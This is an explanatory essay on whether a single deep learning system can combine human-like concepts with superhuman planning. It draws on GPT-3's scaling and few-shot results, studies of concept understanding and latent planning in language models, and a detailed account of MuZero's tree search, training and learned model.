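# Can one deep learning system combine human-like concepts with superhuman planning? The evidence from GPT-3 and MuZero to 2026

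## The question and the terms it needs

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that uses large neural networks, systems that get their abilities from data or practice rather than from rules written by a programmer. By 2020 it had produced two systems with almost opposite strengths. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) showed that GPT-3, a network that the company OpenAI trained to continue passages of text, could handle nearly any subject in ordinary language after a few examples. But GPT-3 did poorly on problems that needed several dependent steps. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) reported that MuZero, a system from the London laboratory DeepMind, reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) without being given the rules. However, each trained copy of MuZero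 could play only one game.

The question is whether one trained system can have concepts that sort cases roughly as people's do, across the range of subjects people talk about, and also plan better than the best people. On a weak reading, the system only needs to have both abilities, which anyone can achieve by bundling a chatbot with a chess engine. On the strong reading, it must also use the concepts in its planning, so that it could plan better than any person in a matter that somebody had only described to it in words.

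### How a network learns, and what search adds

A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Numbers enter the first layer, each layer transforms them, and the last layer outputs an answer. The strengths of the connections between units, called weights, determine what the network does, and training sets them. In the usual training procedure, described in the glossary of *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016), a program repeatedly calculates how a measure of error would change with each weight, then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error. The numbers that pass between layers while the network runs are called activations, and researchers read or alter them to study what happens inside the network.

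A language model learns by predicting text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment, and its error is large when it gave the actual one a low probability. No one directly teaches it concepts such as "bridge", and researchers disagree about what it learns from this training. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue that a network that must continue thousands of different descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge, in many languages, predicts better if it forms one internal representation that all of them lead to. They reject the deflationary view that the model has only tallied, on an enormous scale, which words tend to follow which.

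In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, and training makes the ones that earn a reward more likely. The reward may be the score in a game, or it may be a checkable reward, which comes from an automatic test of correctness such as a proof checker or a known answer. Developers now train language models this way too. A reasoning model is a language model that has learned through reinforcement learning to write out its working at length, in a chain of thought, before it answers.

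MuZero's network estimates which move is best (its policy) and how good the current position is (its value). A separate program, the search, uses these estimates to look further ahead. It tries a move hypothetically, uses the network to evaluate the resulting position, tries a reply, and so builds a tree of possible continuations. MuZero and its predecessor AlphaZero use Monte Carlo tree search, which spends more of its trials on the branches that have looked promising so far. The system also needs a world model to predict what each action leads to. Programmers gave AlphaZero the rules of each game for this purpose, whereas MuZero learned a model to use instead.

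Search can also provide training targets for the network. The move that tree search selects is usually better than the network's initial guess, so training shifts that guess towards the selected move. Training a network to give directly the answer that a slower process reached is called distillation.

### Understanding, reasoning, planning

Conceptual understanding is the ability to define, recognise, produce and apply an idea correctly across varied and unfamiliar cases. People who can state a definition can usually do the rest, so teachers seldom check further. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested seven language models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. Where the definition was right, they still failed 40% of the tasks that asked them to produce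 an instance and 40% of those that asked them to edit one. For recognising instances the failure rate was 0.55, on a scale where pure guessing scores 1, so the raw error was a little over a quarter. OpenAI's GPT-4o, for example, explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, failed to complete a verse in it, and then judged correctly that its own line did not rhyme. A test of definitions alone would have missed these failures. However, newer models have since replaced all seven, so the figures do not show how wide the gap is today. Failing to produce an instance also does not always mean failing to understand, since many people can define iambic pentameter but cannot keep it up for fourteen lines.

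Whether a system's concepts are human-like depends on its mistakes as well as its successes. A person who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work on people because human misunderstandings are few and systematic, so a handful of well-chosen questions can rule them out. A system that misunderstands a concept in ways people don't could pass the same exam and still misunderstand it.

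Reasoning is reaching a conclusion through steps that each depend on earlier ones, as in a proof. Planning is choosing actions by working out what they would lead to. People often plan by reasoning, but MuZero's tree search plans without producing anything like an argument. Much reasoning also establishes what is true without choosing an action.

Recalling a plan is easy to mistake for finding one. A commuter who takes the number 12 bus whenever the trains stop is recalling a plan she worked out years ago. She would have to find a new one if the number 12 were not running either. Inside a network, information about later outputs can also be mistaken for planning. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) give the example of a model that can only print 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A researcher could probably read the coming numbers off its activations, but printing them takes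 no planning. Hanna and Ameisen therefore set two conditions for planning. The model must have an internal representation of a later word that causes it to produce that word, and the same representation must shape the words in between so that they lead up to it.

### What "superhuman" claims

A system is superhuman if it does better than the best people at a stated task under stated conditions. Beating the average person is a much weaker achievement. GPT-3 correctly answered 65.2% of a set of analogy questions from the SAT, the American college entrance test, compared with 57% for the average applicant, but that does not make it superhuman at analogies. MuZero's results on Atari video games need the same care, because *MuZero* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2020), the developer's own account, gives them as percentages of the scores of human testers, who were not champions.

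Whether a system counts as superhuman depends on the test conditions as much as on the opponents. When MuZero had 50 seconds for each move in Go instead of a tenth of a second, its Elo rating rose by more than 1,000 points, which Schrittwieser and colleagues compare to the gap between a strong amateur and the strongest professional. So "superhuman" describes the network together with its search and the time allowed per move, rather than the network alone. For a language model, the conditions also include the harness, the software around the model that controls its inputs, memory and permitted actions.

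### Four senses of "combine"

People who say that a system combines language with planning may mean any of four different designs. Suppose a traveller writes to a travel assistant: "The operator has cancelled the 9:15, my sister's wedding starts at two, and my father, who walks with a stick, is with me." A good answer needs concepts to recognise that they must arrive before the wedding starts and that four minutes is too short for the father to change trains across a large station. It also needs planning to find trains, coaches and taxis that connect in time.

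In the loosest sense, separate modules pass messages. A language model turns the note into a formal problem with a starting point, a deadline and a minimum time for each change. A route planner solves the problem, and the language model puts the result back into sentences. *Inspire or Predict?* (2025) describes a similar design for large planning problems, in which language models assist a system that breaks a problem into sub-tasks, and an existing planner solves those one after another. The weak spot is the message between modules, because if the language model does not lengthen the minimum time for changes, the planner will return a route that is optimal for the formal problem but not for the traveller.

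An outside search can instead call the language model at every step. A program keeps a tree of partial journeys, has the model suggest the next leg and rate each partial journey, and explores the better ones further. The model can therefore take the father's stick into account in every judgement. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) built such a system for chess and three other board games. Their network proposed moves, evaluated them and predicted the resulting positions, so the search needed no separate program to apply the rules.

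The language model can also write the whole search out as text. It writes that the 9:40 via York would arrive at 1:20 but allows four minutes to change trains, rejects that route, tries a coach, checks the time again, and then replies. Schultz and colleagues also built this version. They turned search trees into text and trained the network on them until it could expand a position, evaluate the results and pass those evaluations back to the first move, all in a single run without an external controller. Reasoning models learn to do something similar through reward. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes how reinforcement learning moves language models from predicting the next word towards searching and checking as they go.

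Finally, the look-ahead may happen inside the network. The assistant immediately answers, "take the 9:50 coach and then a taxi", without showing any working. If it compared routes, it did so in its activations, a process that *Where's the Plan?* (2026) and Hanna and Ameisen both call latent planning. We cannot tell from the answer alone whether it planned the route or recalled it, so the evidence has to come from the network's internals.

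The best-known case is the chess program Leela Chess Zero. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied its policy network with search switched off. A small auxiliary model could predict the best move two turns ahead from the network's activations with 92% accuracy, in positions where the network found a single best line. They also replaced the activations on the square where that later move would land with values from a slightly altered board. This lowered the network's confidence in the correct first move, and the average effect was equivalent to a drop from 50% to 13%. Because they chose hard puzzles that the network solved, the results show that look-ahead occurs but not how often. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs of look-ahead up to seven moves deep,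 and *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) found that learned habits can override the look-ahead.

That network has no language, and the known cases in language models are more modest. Hanna and Ameisen studied Qwen-3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and found that the 14-billion-parameter version writes "an" because it is already set to write "accountant" next. Given the first line of a rhyming couplet, the models often had a rhyming word available early but seldom built the second line towards it.

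A single network that searches in text or in its activations counts as one trained system, but a set of separate modules does not. Designs that use an outside search program are harder to classify. MuZero is one of them, so a strict rule against outside search would exclude the system that made the question interesting. Distillation blurs the line further because it moves ability from the search program into the network. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), another survey, distinguishes planning by an outside search with a learned guide from planning that training builds into the model, and predicts that future systems will merge the two. Schultz and colleagues' network has the form of a language model but learned only from records of games, so it could not help with the wedding party.

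### Four views, and where they part

One view is that a network trained to predict text at sufficient scale acquires concepts, because it could not otherwise predict such varied writing so well. A second is that planning comes from search and from trying actions and learning what follows, and that text is no substitute. A third, which Lake and colleagues put forward before either GPT-3 or MuZero existed, is that neither kind of system has human-like concepts, because recognising patterns is different from building causal models that explain the world. A fourth is that one system can combine concepts and planning if a network that has learned its concepts from text is trained further to search and act.

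The views part on these points:

- Do language models grasp concepts, or only describe them? Those who credit text prediction expect the gap between defining an idea and using it to close as models improve. Those who side with Lake and colleagues expect it to reopen wherever the cases are unfamiliar.
- Can a language model plan without an outside search program? Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, tested eleven open models and found that planning split into two abilities. Larger models with longer working got better at judging what a single action does, but hardly better at judging whether a goal can be reached at all. The largest had 27 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to the leading commercial systems.
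- Can this kind of network do the necessary computation at a bearable cost? Steven Byrnes (2020), in *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?*, argued that some kinds of information processing fit such networks only at an exorbitant price in performance. If he is right, scale alone may not be enough.
- Does reinforcement learning give language models abilities that people lack, or does it draw out what human writing had already put there?
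- Does the skill survive in a game that the system has never met? An unfamiliar game is the nearest thing to a clean test of finding a plan against recalling one, although a harness that supplies notes or strategy can spoil it.
- Do concepts stay human-like when performance becomes superhuman? Nothing in MuZero's training required its internal states to match the real position on the board, let alone the categories of a human player. Schrittwieser and colleagues counted that freedom as a strength of the design. A language model starts from human categories, and it is an open question whether training for superhuman results would leave them in place.

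## The view that predicting text gives a network concepts

Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), a response to GPT-3, sets out the case for this view at length. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. What people write depends on the world they are writing about, so text carries traces of causes, physical objects, motives and logic.
2. A network that keeps getting better at predicting such text must at some point model those things, because it will have used up the easier ways to improve.
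3. Prediction improves by a regular amount as developers enlarge the network, its training text and the computation they spend on it.
4. So larger networks should acquire concepts, and later the ability to reason, without any new method of learning.

The conclusion does not quite follow, because a network might have to grow larger than anyone could afford before it acquired concepts. In *larger language models may disappoint you*, the pseudonymous blogger nost (2021) accepted most of the enthusiasts' case but pointed out that it also needs each affordable improvement in prediction to make a network noticeably more capable. Branwen's evidence for this was that GPT-3 could do things that its smaller predecessor, GPT-2, could not, so the argument depends heavily on what GPT-3 could really do.

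### What it means to predict well

The error that training reduces in a language model is the cross-entropy loss, the average penalty over a text's n tokens (words or word fragments):

L = −(1/n) × [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)]

Here p(x₂ | x₁) is the probability the model assigned to the second token given the first. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is in bits.

Suppose a character in a story puts melted ice cream in the freezer, and the story continues, "by morning it had frozen". A model that gives "frozen" a probability of 1/16 has a loss of four bits on that word. A model that has learned what freezers do might give it 1/2, for a loss of one bit. If the passage is 300 tokens long and freezing never comes up again, the three-bit difference lowers the average loss by 0.01 bits per token.

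Branwen supports the second premise by counting bits per character. A program that guesses characters at random needs 8 bits for each. Learning which letters are common reduces that to about 5, and learning which words exist reduces it to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits the sentences start to make sense, and further gains are tiny. Over a short sentence, a model that usually predicts "she" for Janelle beats one that picks the pronoun at random by less than 0.02 bits per character. Branwen puts human performance at about 0.7 bits and argues that the remaining gap consists of what we would call understanding, such as knowing whether a character is still alive, what happens to ice cream in a freezer, or what each of a dozen scheming dinner guests wants.

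These figures are rough, but training does reward a network for getting facts about freezers right. The reward is very small, though, and the network could gain the same 0.01 bits by memorising more footballers' names. Branwen raised this worry too, and admitted that before GPT-3 the argument had long felt "too much like a magic trick".

### Why supporters expected the loss to keep falling

The third premise comes from measurement. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks with anything from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, or weights. With enough text, the loss followed a simple curve:

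L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

N is the number of parameters, excluding those that only encode vocabulary and position, and the loss uses natural logarithms. Doubling N multiplies the loss by about 0.95, so halving the loss would take roughly 9,000 times as many parameters. The loss followed similar curves for the amount of text and computation, while the network's shape, such as its depth relative to its width, hardly mattered. Kaplan and colleagues advised developers who had ten times the computation to make the network about five times larger and train it on only twice as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says this advice led to very large models such as GPT-3.

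The loss curve cannot reach zero, because no reader could predict every word of a text. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes the scaling law as L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α), where C is size, data or computation and L∞ is the floor. It treats the law as a local description of particular experiments, because different training regimes give different slopes. The 2022 Chinchilla scaling study also allowed for an irreducible loss inherent in language, as *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains.

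More importantly for the argument, these laws predict only the loss. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether a lower loss would improve performance on actual language tasks. They compared the smooth fall in loss to economic growth, which can look smooth without showing which inventions produced it.

### What GPT-3 could do in 2020

OpenAI built GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and trained it on 300 billion tokens. Filtered web pages made up 60% of the training mix, and the rest came from books, Wikipedia and pages linked on Reddit. The model could take in 2,048 tokens at once, or about 1,400 words. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports that the power law held, with only slight deviations, as computation grew another hundredfold.

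Branwen wrote that the loss had halved, from about 3.3 for GPT-2 to 1.73 for GPT-3. That comparison appears to mix units, because the first figure is in bits and the second seems to use natural logarithms, as Kaplan and colleagues did. In natural-log units, the loss fell by about a quarter, from about 2.3 to 1.73. If anything, this helps the argument, since a smaller fall in loss produced the same new abilities.

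Few-shot learning was the ability that most impressed supporters. Until then, developers had usually adapted a language model to a task by training it further on thousands of examples. With few-shot prompting, the user instead puts some worked examples (usually 10 to 100 for GPT-3) in the prompt, and the model's weights do not change. For example, if the prompt contains twenty English sentences, each followed by its French translation, and then one more English sentence, the most probable continuation is the French translation of that last sentence. One-shot prompting gives a single example, and zero-shot prompting gives only an instruction.

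Two of the tests bear fairly directly on concepts. In LAMBADA, the model must supply the last word of a passage, and that word makes sense only to a reader who has followed the whole paragraph. In one item, two people hurry along by torchlight after one has warned the other of a step in the rock. The last line says that there is more than a..., and the missing word is "step". GPT-3 got 76.2% right with no examples and 86.4% with several, against a previous best of 68.0%. Some of the gain from examples has little to do with comprehension, because without them nothing indicates that the answer should be exactly one word that ends the sentence.

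The other test gave GPT-3 the definition of an invented word and asked for a sentence using it. Told that a "Burringo" is a car with very fast acceleration, GPT-3 wrote about one in the family garage that the father drives to work. Told that to "screeg" something is to swing a sword at it, it wrote about two people who "screeghed at each other" before going out for ice cream. All five of its sentences were at least passable, and the testers did not discard any attempts. But five sentences are a very small sample, and the Burringo sentence would suit any car, so it shows that GPT-3 had picked up "car" from the definition but not whether it had picked up "fast".

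Arithmetic bears more on reasoning, since each digit of a sum can depend on a carry from the one before. With examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored as follows:

| Digits in each number | Addition | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 98.9% |
| 3 | 80.2% | 94.2% |
| 4 | 25–26% | 25–26% |
| 5 | 9–10% | 9–10% |

GPT-3 also got 29.2% of two-digit multiplications right, and 21.3% of problems such as 9 × (7 + 5). The next largest model in the study, with 13 billion parameters, solved two-digit addition and subtraction only about half the time and the other arithmetic problems less than 10% of the time. Arithmetic skill had jumped suddenly while loss fell smoothly, much as Kaplan and colleagues had thought possible.

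GPT-3 had not simply memorised the sums. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports that a search of the training text found only 17 of the test's 2,000 three-digit additions, and that many wrong answers came from failing to carry a 1. But GPT-3 does not seem to have been using the school method with occasional slips either. If it had been, its 80% score on three-digit addition would mean it got each digit right about 93% of the time, and it should have scored about 70% on five-digit addition instead of 10%. Part of the trouble may be the way numbers were divided into tokens for the model, which Branwen blames for some of its poor arithmetic.

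GPT-3 did worst when it had to compare two pieces of text. In the Word-in-Context test, the task is to determine whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. For example, an "outfitter" can be someone who provides everything for a safari or a shop that sells boots. GPT-3 scored 49.4%, no better than guessing. In adversarial natural language inference, the task is to determine whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, using items chosen for their difficulty. All the smaller models scored about 33%, again the rate for guessing. GPT-3 did little better overall, although in the third of three rounds it covered almost half the distance between guessing and the best system of the time. GPT-3's developers suggested that a model that processes text only from left to right may be badly suited to looking back and comparing.

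These results are all from 2020, and newer models have long since surpassed them. Nost pointed out that a few-shot score depends both on whether a model can do a task and on whether it can guess which task the user has in mind, and that larger models improve at both. The two are hard to separate in GPT-3's best result with jumbled words, where it had to remove stray punctuation from inside a word. Its accuracy rose from 8% with no examples to 67% with many, which its developers took as a sign that it was learning the task on the spot. But the instruction said only to "unscramble the letters", and the examples may just have clarified what that meant.

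Nost's other complaint was that on most tasks GPT-3 did about as well as BERT-Large, a model some 500 times smaller that developers had trained further for each task. Either GPT-3 had learned far more than prompting could bring out, or most of its extra size had added very little. Some evidence supports the first possibility. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021, since updated) describes how researchers in 2022 got much better reasoning out of large language models by including worked steps in the prompt's examples, or just by adding "Let's think step by step". In the GPT-3 tests, the model had to answer straight away. Later sceptics tested GPT-3 on other questions, such as ones about everyday physical situations, and reached harsher conclusions.

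### What supporters inferred about planning

The essay *Developmental Stages of GPTs* (2020) noted that GPT-3could keep a plot going but could not plan its ending. On Branwen's account of the loss, the first skill should appear before the second, because keeping track of a plot helps to predict nearly every sentence of a story, whereas knowing where the story is heading helps with only a few. Branwen expected that one of the last errors to disappear would be choosing words that do nothing to build towards an essay's conclusion. A supporter could therefore expect larger models to overcome GPT-3's weakness at planning.

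Branwen added in a later appendix that a network learns to imitate planners by predicting what people write, because much of that writing records their plans and how these turned out. His example is SayCan, a robot system that uses a language model. Asked to bring a can of Coke, the model worked out the steps, and the robot often carried them out successfully.

This argument has a difficulty if the aim is superhuman planning, because prediction never rewards a move better than the one on the page. As nost observed, much of the task of predicting text is working out what mistakes the writer is about to make, and making them too. A network that perfectly predicted a club player's chess games would play the blunders. It might well be able to find better moves than it played, and some text does demand more than its writer could do at speed. For example, to predict the answer printed under a long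 calculation, a network has to produce it at once. At most, the argument explains how a network could come to plan like the people whose writing it was trained on, and perhaps somewhat better if someone found a way to draw out any greater ability.

The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, says that scaling up pure prediction "is likely to hit limits", partly because the training counts every token as equally important, and suggests reinforcement learning as one possible addition. In 2020, Branwen wondered whether people would soon be discussing a model vastly larger than GPT-3 as the backbone of a MuZero-like agent that learns and plans across thousands of tasks. A note from October 2025 gives the answer to that question as "Roughly, yes."

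### Does a low loss show that a network has concepts?

Two networks might both give "frozen" a probability of one half, one because it has some usable representation of temperature and the other because it was trained on thousands of sentences in which "frozen" comes soon after "freezer". Their loss on the word is identical, because the loss depends only on the probability, not on how the network computed it. A network can also reach a low loss on whole texts by many different internal computations, so we can't tell from the loss alone which one it used.

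Branwen anticipated this objection. "Neural nets are lazy", Branwen writes, meaning that training finds shortcuts and memorised fragments first because they are the easiest to learn. The essay argues that shortcuts become less useful as the text becomes larger and more varied. A network could probably store tens of thousands of separate sums in the space needed for a general method of addition, so at first storing them takes less room. But it cannot store every sum on the internet, and trying to would use up more and more of the network. Eventually the simplest way to predict all the sums is to learn addition.

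This reply works well for arithmetic and grammar, where text contains many variations on the same few rules. It is weaker for subjects people seldom write about, and Branwen concedes that there may be too few examples of rare problems for a network to do better than memorise. The reply is also a claim about whether a network eventually memorises or learns the rules. GPT-3 was trained on much of the web, and its arithmetic was too accurate for a lookup table and too erratic for the method taught in school, so it had evidently stopped somewhere between the two.

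The reply also does not show that the network would learn human concepts. It might use unfamiliar categories and predict text just as well. But the text contains people's confusions as well as their knowledge. To predict what someone who thinks whales are fish will write, a network needs some grasp of that person's idea of a fish as well as the biologist's. This pushes the network towards human categories, although it does not guarantee that the network uses them in its own answers to questions.

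The remaining question is how quickly lower loss turns into ability. In 2021 nost expected larger models to become more reliable without becoming smart in any way that GPT-3 was not, but by the end of that year no longer fully endorsed everything in the post. Branwen judged in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022) that the hypothesis was holding up. On the whole Branwen was closer to the truth, since later models are far better than GPT-3 at reasoning as well as far more reliable. But their developers also used reinforcement learning and long chains of thought, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from predicting text.

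## The view that planning comes from search and experience

People who hold the second view think a machine can avoid copying human mistakes if it acts for itself and uses search to improve on its first guesses. The best evidence is MuZero, which Schrittwieser and colleagues trained only on games it had played itself.

### How MuZero chooses a move

MuZero's network consists of three functions:

- **Representation**, s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ), turns recent observations into a list of numbers called a hidden state. In Go the observations are the last eight board positions. In chess they are the last 100, because the network could not otherwise predict some draws. In Atari games they are the last 32 screen images and the actions that went with them.
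- **Dynamics**, (rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ), takes a hidden state and a possible action, and returns the immediate reward and the next hidden state.
- **Prediction**, (pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ), takes a hidden state and returns the policy (a probability for each move) and the value.

The program can look many moves ahead by applying g repeatedly, without using the real board. AlphaZero's search used the rules at every step to determine where a move led, which moves were legal and whether the game was over. MuZero gets a list of legal moves only for the current position. Deeper in the tree, its search can try illegal moves or play on after checkmate. In practice, the network quickly learns to give almost no probability to moves that never occur in its games, and training teaches it to keep predicting the same result after a game ends.

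Before each real move, the program runs 800 passes of tree search in board games, or 50 in Atari. One pass goes like this:

1. Starting from the current position, the program repeatedly picks the move with the highest score under the formula below, until it reaches a move that it has not yet tried.
2. It applies g once to get the hidden state after that move, and f once to get a policy and value for it. The result becomes a new node in the tree.
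3. It passes the new value back along the path. Each move on the path gains one visit, and its average value changes to include the new result.

The formula for picking a move a is:

score(a) = Q(a) + P(a) × [√ΣN / (1 + N(a))] × [c₁ + ln((ΣN + c₂ + 1) / c₂)]

Q(a) is the average value found so far after move a, P(a) is the prior probability that the policy gave the move, N(a) is the number of visits to it, and ΣN is the total number of visits to all moves from that position. The constants are c₁ = 1.25 and c₂ = 19,652. Because c₂ is so large, the last bracket hardly changes during a search, starting at 1.25 and still below 1.3 after 800 visits.

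Suppose the search has visited two moves. Move A has a prior of 0.6, 10 visits and an average value of 0.50, on a scale where 1 is a win. Move B has a prior of 0.3, 2 visits and an average value of 0.45. The visits total 12, so √ΣN is about 3.46.

- A scores 0.50 + 0.6 × (3.46 / 11) × 1.25, or about 0.74.
- B scores 0.45 + 0.3 × (3.46 / 3) × 1.25, or about 0.88.

The program tries B next because it has hardly explored B, although A looks better on both counts. If the new trial returns 0.60, B's average rises to 0.50 and B stays ahead. If it returns 0.30, B's average falls to 0.40 and the search goes back to A, which then scores slightly higher (0.746 against 0.738). The program thus divides its effort between moves that have done well and moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried.

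After the last pass, MuZero picks its real move according to how often the search visited each one. In Atari, the chance of picking a move is proportional to N^(1/T), where N is the number of visits and T is a "temperature" that falls from 1 to 0.25 during training. If the search visited one move 30 times and another 20 times, MuZero would pick the first 60% of the time early in training and about 84% of the time at the end.

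### How MuZero learns

The latest version of the network plays games against itself, searching before every move. It stores the positions, moves and rewards, along with the visit counts and value from each search. Meanwhile a training program draws positions from the stored games. It encodes a position with h, feeds the moves that actually came next through g, and compares the network's predictions with the record at each step. The full loss is:

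loss = Σₖ [ lʳ(u, r) + lᵛ(z, v) + lᵖ(π, p) ] + c‖θ‖²

The sum runs from the starting position to five moves later. The last term only discourages very large weights. The others compare each prediction with its target:

- The target for the policy p is π, the share of visits that the search gave to each move.
- The target for the value v is z. In board games, this is the final result: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw or +1 for a win. Atari games can last half an hour, so there z is the reward over the next ten steps plus the search's estimate of what would follow, with later amounts counting slightly less.
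- The target for the reward r is u, the reward that the game actually gave. The board games have no rewards before the end, so training leaves this term out.

The policy target trains the network to reproduce the search's choices, so each new search starts from better guesses and finds even better moves. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, lists this coupling of search and learning among the main reasons MuZero matters.

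The method needs an enormous amount of play. For each board game, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained the network for a million steps of 2,048 positions each, drawn from the million most recent games. They used 16 of Google's AI chips to train the network and 1,000 to play the games. For each Atari game, MuZero trained on 20 billion frames, which took 12 hours. A person playing continuously at 60 frames a second would need more than ten years to see as many.

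### What the method achieved

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and was slightly stronger at Go, even though its network did less computation for each position in the search. Its ratings come from games against other programs, not people, so the claim that it is superhuman is based mainly on AlphaZero's earlier record.

On the 57 Atari games, MuZero's median score was 2,041% of the human testers' level. The previous best system, R2D2, which did not plan ahead, had reached 1,921% after training on nearly twice as many frames, and MuZero beat it in 42 of the games. A variant called MuZero Reanalyze learned more from each frame by returning to old games and searching them again with the newest network. It used a hundredth as many frames as MuZero and reached a median of 731%, against 431% for the best earlier system trained on the same amount.

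The median doesn't show that MuZero failed completely in some games. It did worse than the human testers in six. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player needs a long run of correct actions to earn any points, it averaged zero, compared with 4,753 for the testers. In *Skiing* and *Solaris* it scored lower than a program that pressed buttons at random.

Schrittwieser and colleagues also varied how long the trained system could search. In Go, MuZero gained about as much from longer searches as AlphaZero, which searched with the true rules, even at a hundred times the search time used in training. So for this purpose the learned model was as good as a perfect one, although it was trained to predict only five moves ahead. In Atari, longer searches helped only a little, and the gains stopped at around 100 passes. MuZero did well there even with a single pass, which amounts to playing the policy's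 first choice.

Search during training made more difference in Atari. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, copies of MuZero trained with more passes per move learned faster and finished with higher scores. Six passes per move were enough to learn a good policy, even though that is too few to try each of the game's eight actions. When Schrittwieser and colleagues trained the same network with a standard method that uses no search, it learned more slowly and finished with much lower scores than MuZero. This is fairly direct evidence for the second view, because the network's size and the amount of training were the same.

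### What the learned model leaves out

MuZero's model is a model of the world only in a narrow sense, because it is trained only to predict reward, value and policy. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out, the loss does not require the hidden state to contain enough information to reconstruct the board or the screen. Training therefore does not push the model to represent things that never affect the score.

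Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, explained why such a model can still be good enough for planning. Their definition uses the Bellman update, a standard way of estimating how good a situation s is by looking one step ahead:

T_π v(s) = E[ r(s, A) + γ·v(S′) ]

Here π is a policy, A is the action it picks, r is the immediate reward, S′ is the situation that follows, and v gives the value of each situation. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less, and E is the average over possible outcomes. A model is value equivalent to the real environment, for a given set of policies and functions v, if it produces the same updates as the environment for all of them. Fewer models qualify as the set grows, and only a perfect model qualifies when the set includes every possible policy and function.

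A planner does not need a model that matches the environment for every function v, though. In a racing game, for example, clouds might drift across the sky without ever affecting the race. The definition allows a v that scores each situation by its clouds, but that score is not the value of any driving policy. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) therefore requires a model to match the environment only on the true values of policies. Many models meet this condition, including some in which the clouds move backwards, and a planner that uses any of them correctly will still find the best way to drive. Under mild assumptions, reducing MuZero's loss also pushes its model towards meeting this condition.

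The result helps explain how MuZero can plan so well with so little knowledge. A person who has played the racing game can usually say what the sky looked like, but MuZero might have no record of it. Success at planning is therefore weak evidence of human-like concepts, although researchers have found some familiar chess concepts inside AlphaZero.

The guarantee holds only if the model gives the right value to every policy that always makes the same choice in the same situation. If only the best policy's value is wrong, the planner can miss that policy. MuZero, however, learns only from the policies it has played.

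*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested how much this matters by comparing the rewards that MuZero's models predicted for a series of actions with the rewards those actions earned. The study trained 30 copies of MuZero on each of two simple control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft, and 20 copies on the Atari game *Breakout*. Predictions a step or two ahead were very accurate, but the errors grew with distance, even for MuZero's own way of playing. They were larger for series of actions that MuZero was unlikely to choose. In the two control tasks, models from early in training also badly misjudged the better policies that the same copies learned later. If a model underrates a better policy, searching more deeply with that model will not help to find it.

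He and colleagues then removed MuZero's policy from the search, so that the search treated all actions as equally promising. They also replaced the network's value estimates with random play inside the model, so that the result would depend on the model. This search worked with the true rules. With MuZero's model, it worked to some extent in the pole-balancing task and failed completely in the other two. When they put the policy back, search with MuZero's model improved on the policy alone in both control tasks, but less than search with the true rules did, and it did not improve on the policy in *Breakout*.

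So the policy saves time and also keeps the search among actions that MuZero has often tried, where the model is accurate. He and colleagues suspect that the model may help mainly by giving the network a richer way to represent values and policies, and that it does little to discover new plans. Their result does not contradict the tests in Go, because their tasks were small and they deliberately removed parts of the system that normally work together. In Go, MuZero searched with its policy and value estimates, and its model had been trained on a vast number of games. But the result does suggest that MuZero's learned model is reliable mainly in situations similar to those it was trained on.

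### Where the skill comes from

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, measured how much each use of search contributes to MuZero's performance. They trained versions of MuZero on eight tasks: three simulated movement tasks, two Atari games, a simplified *Pac-Man* with many mazes, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and 9×9 Go. Every version could look one step ahead when setting its training targets, and some could also use full tree search for particular purposes. On the scale below, 0% is an untrained network and 100% is the complete system.

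| Use of full tree search | Median score |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
| To set training targets | 68.5% |
| To choose moves during training | 66.7% |
| For both of these | 90.3% |
| For both, and to choose moves after training | 100% |

Search therefore helped mostly during training. It gave the network better moves to imitate and led MuZero into better positions to learn from. After training, the network could usually play nearly as well without searching. The clear exceptions were 9×9 Go and Acrobot, a task where the system has to swing a jointed pendulum upright.

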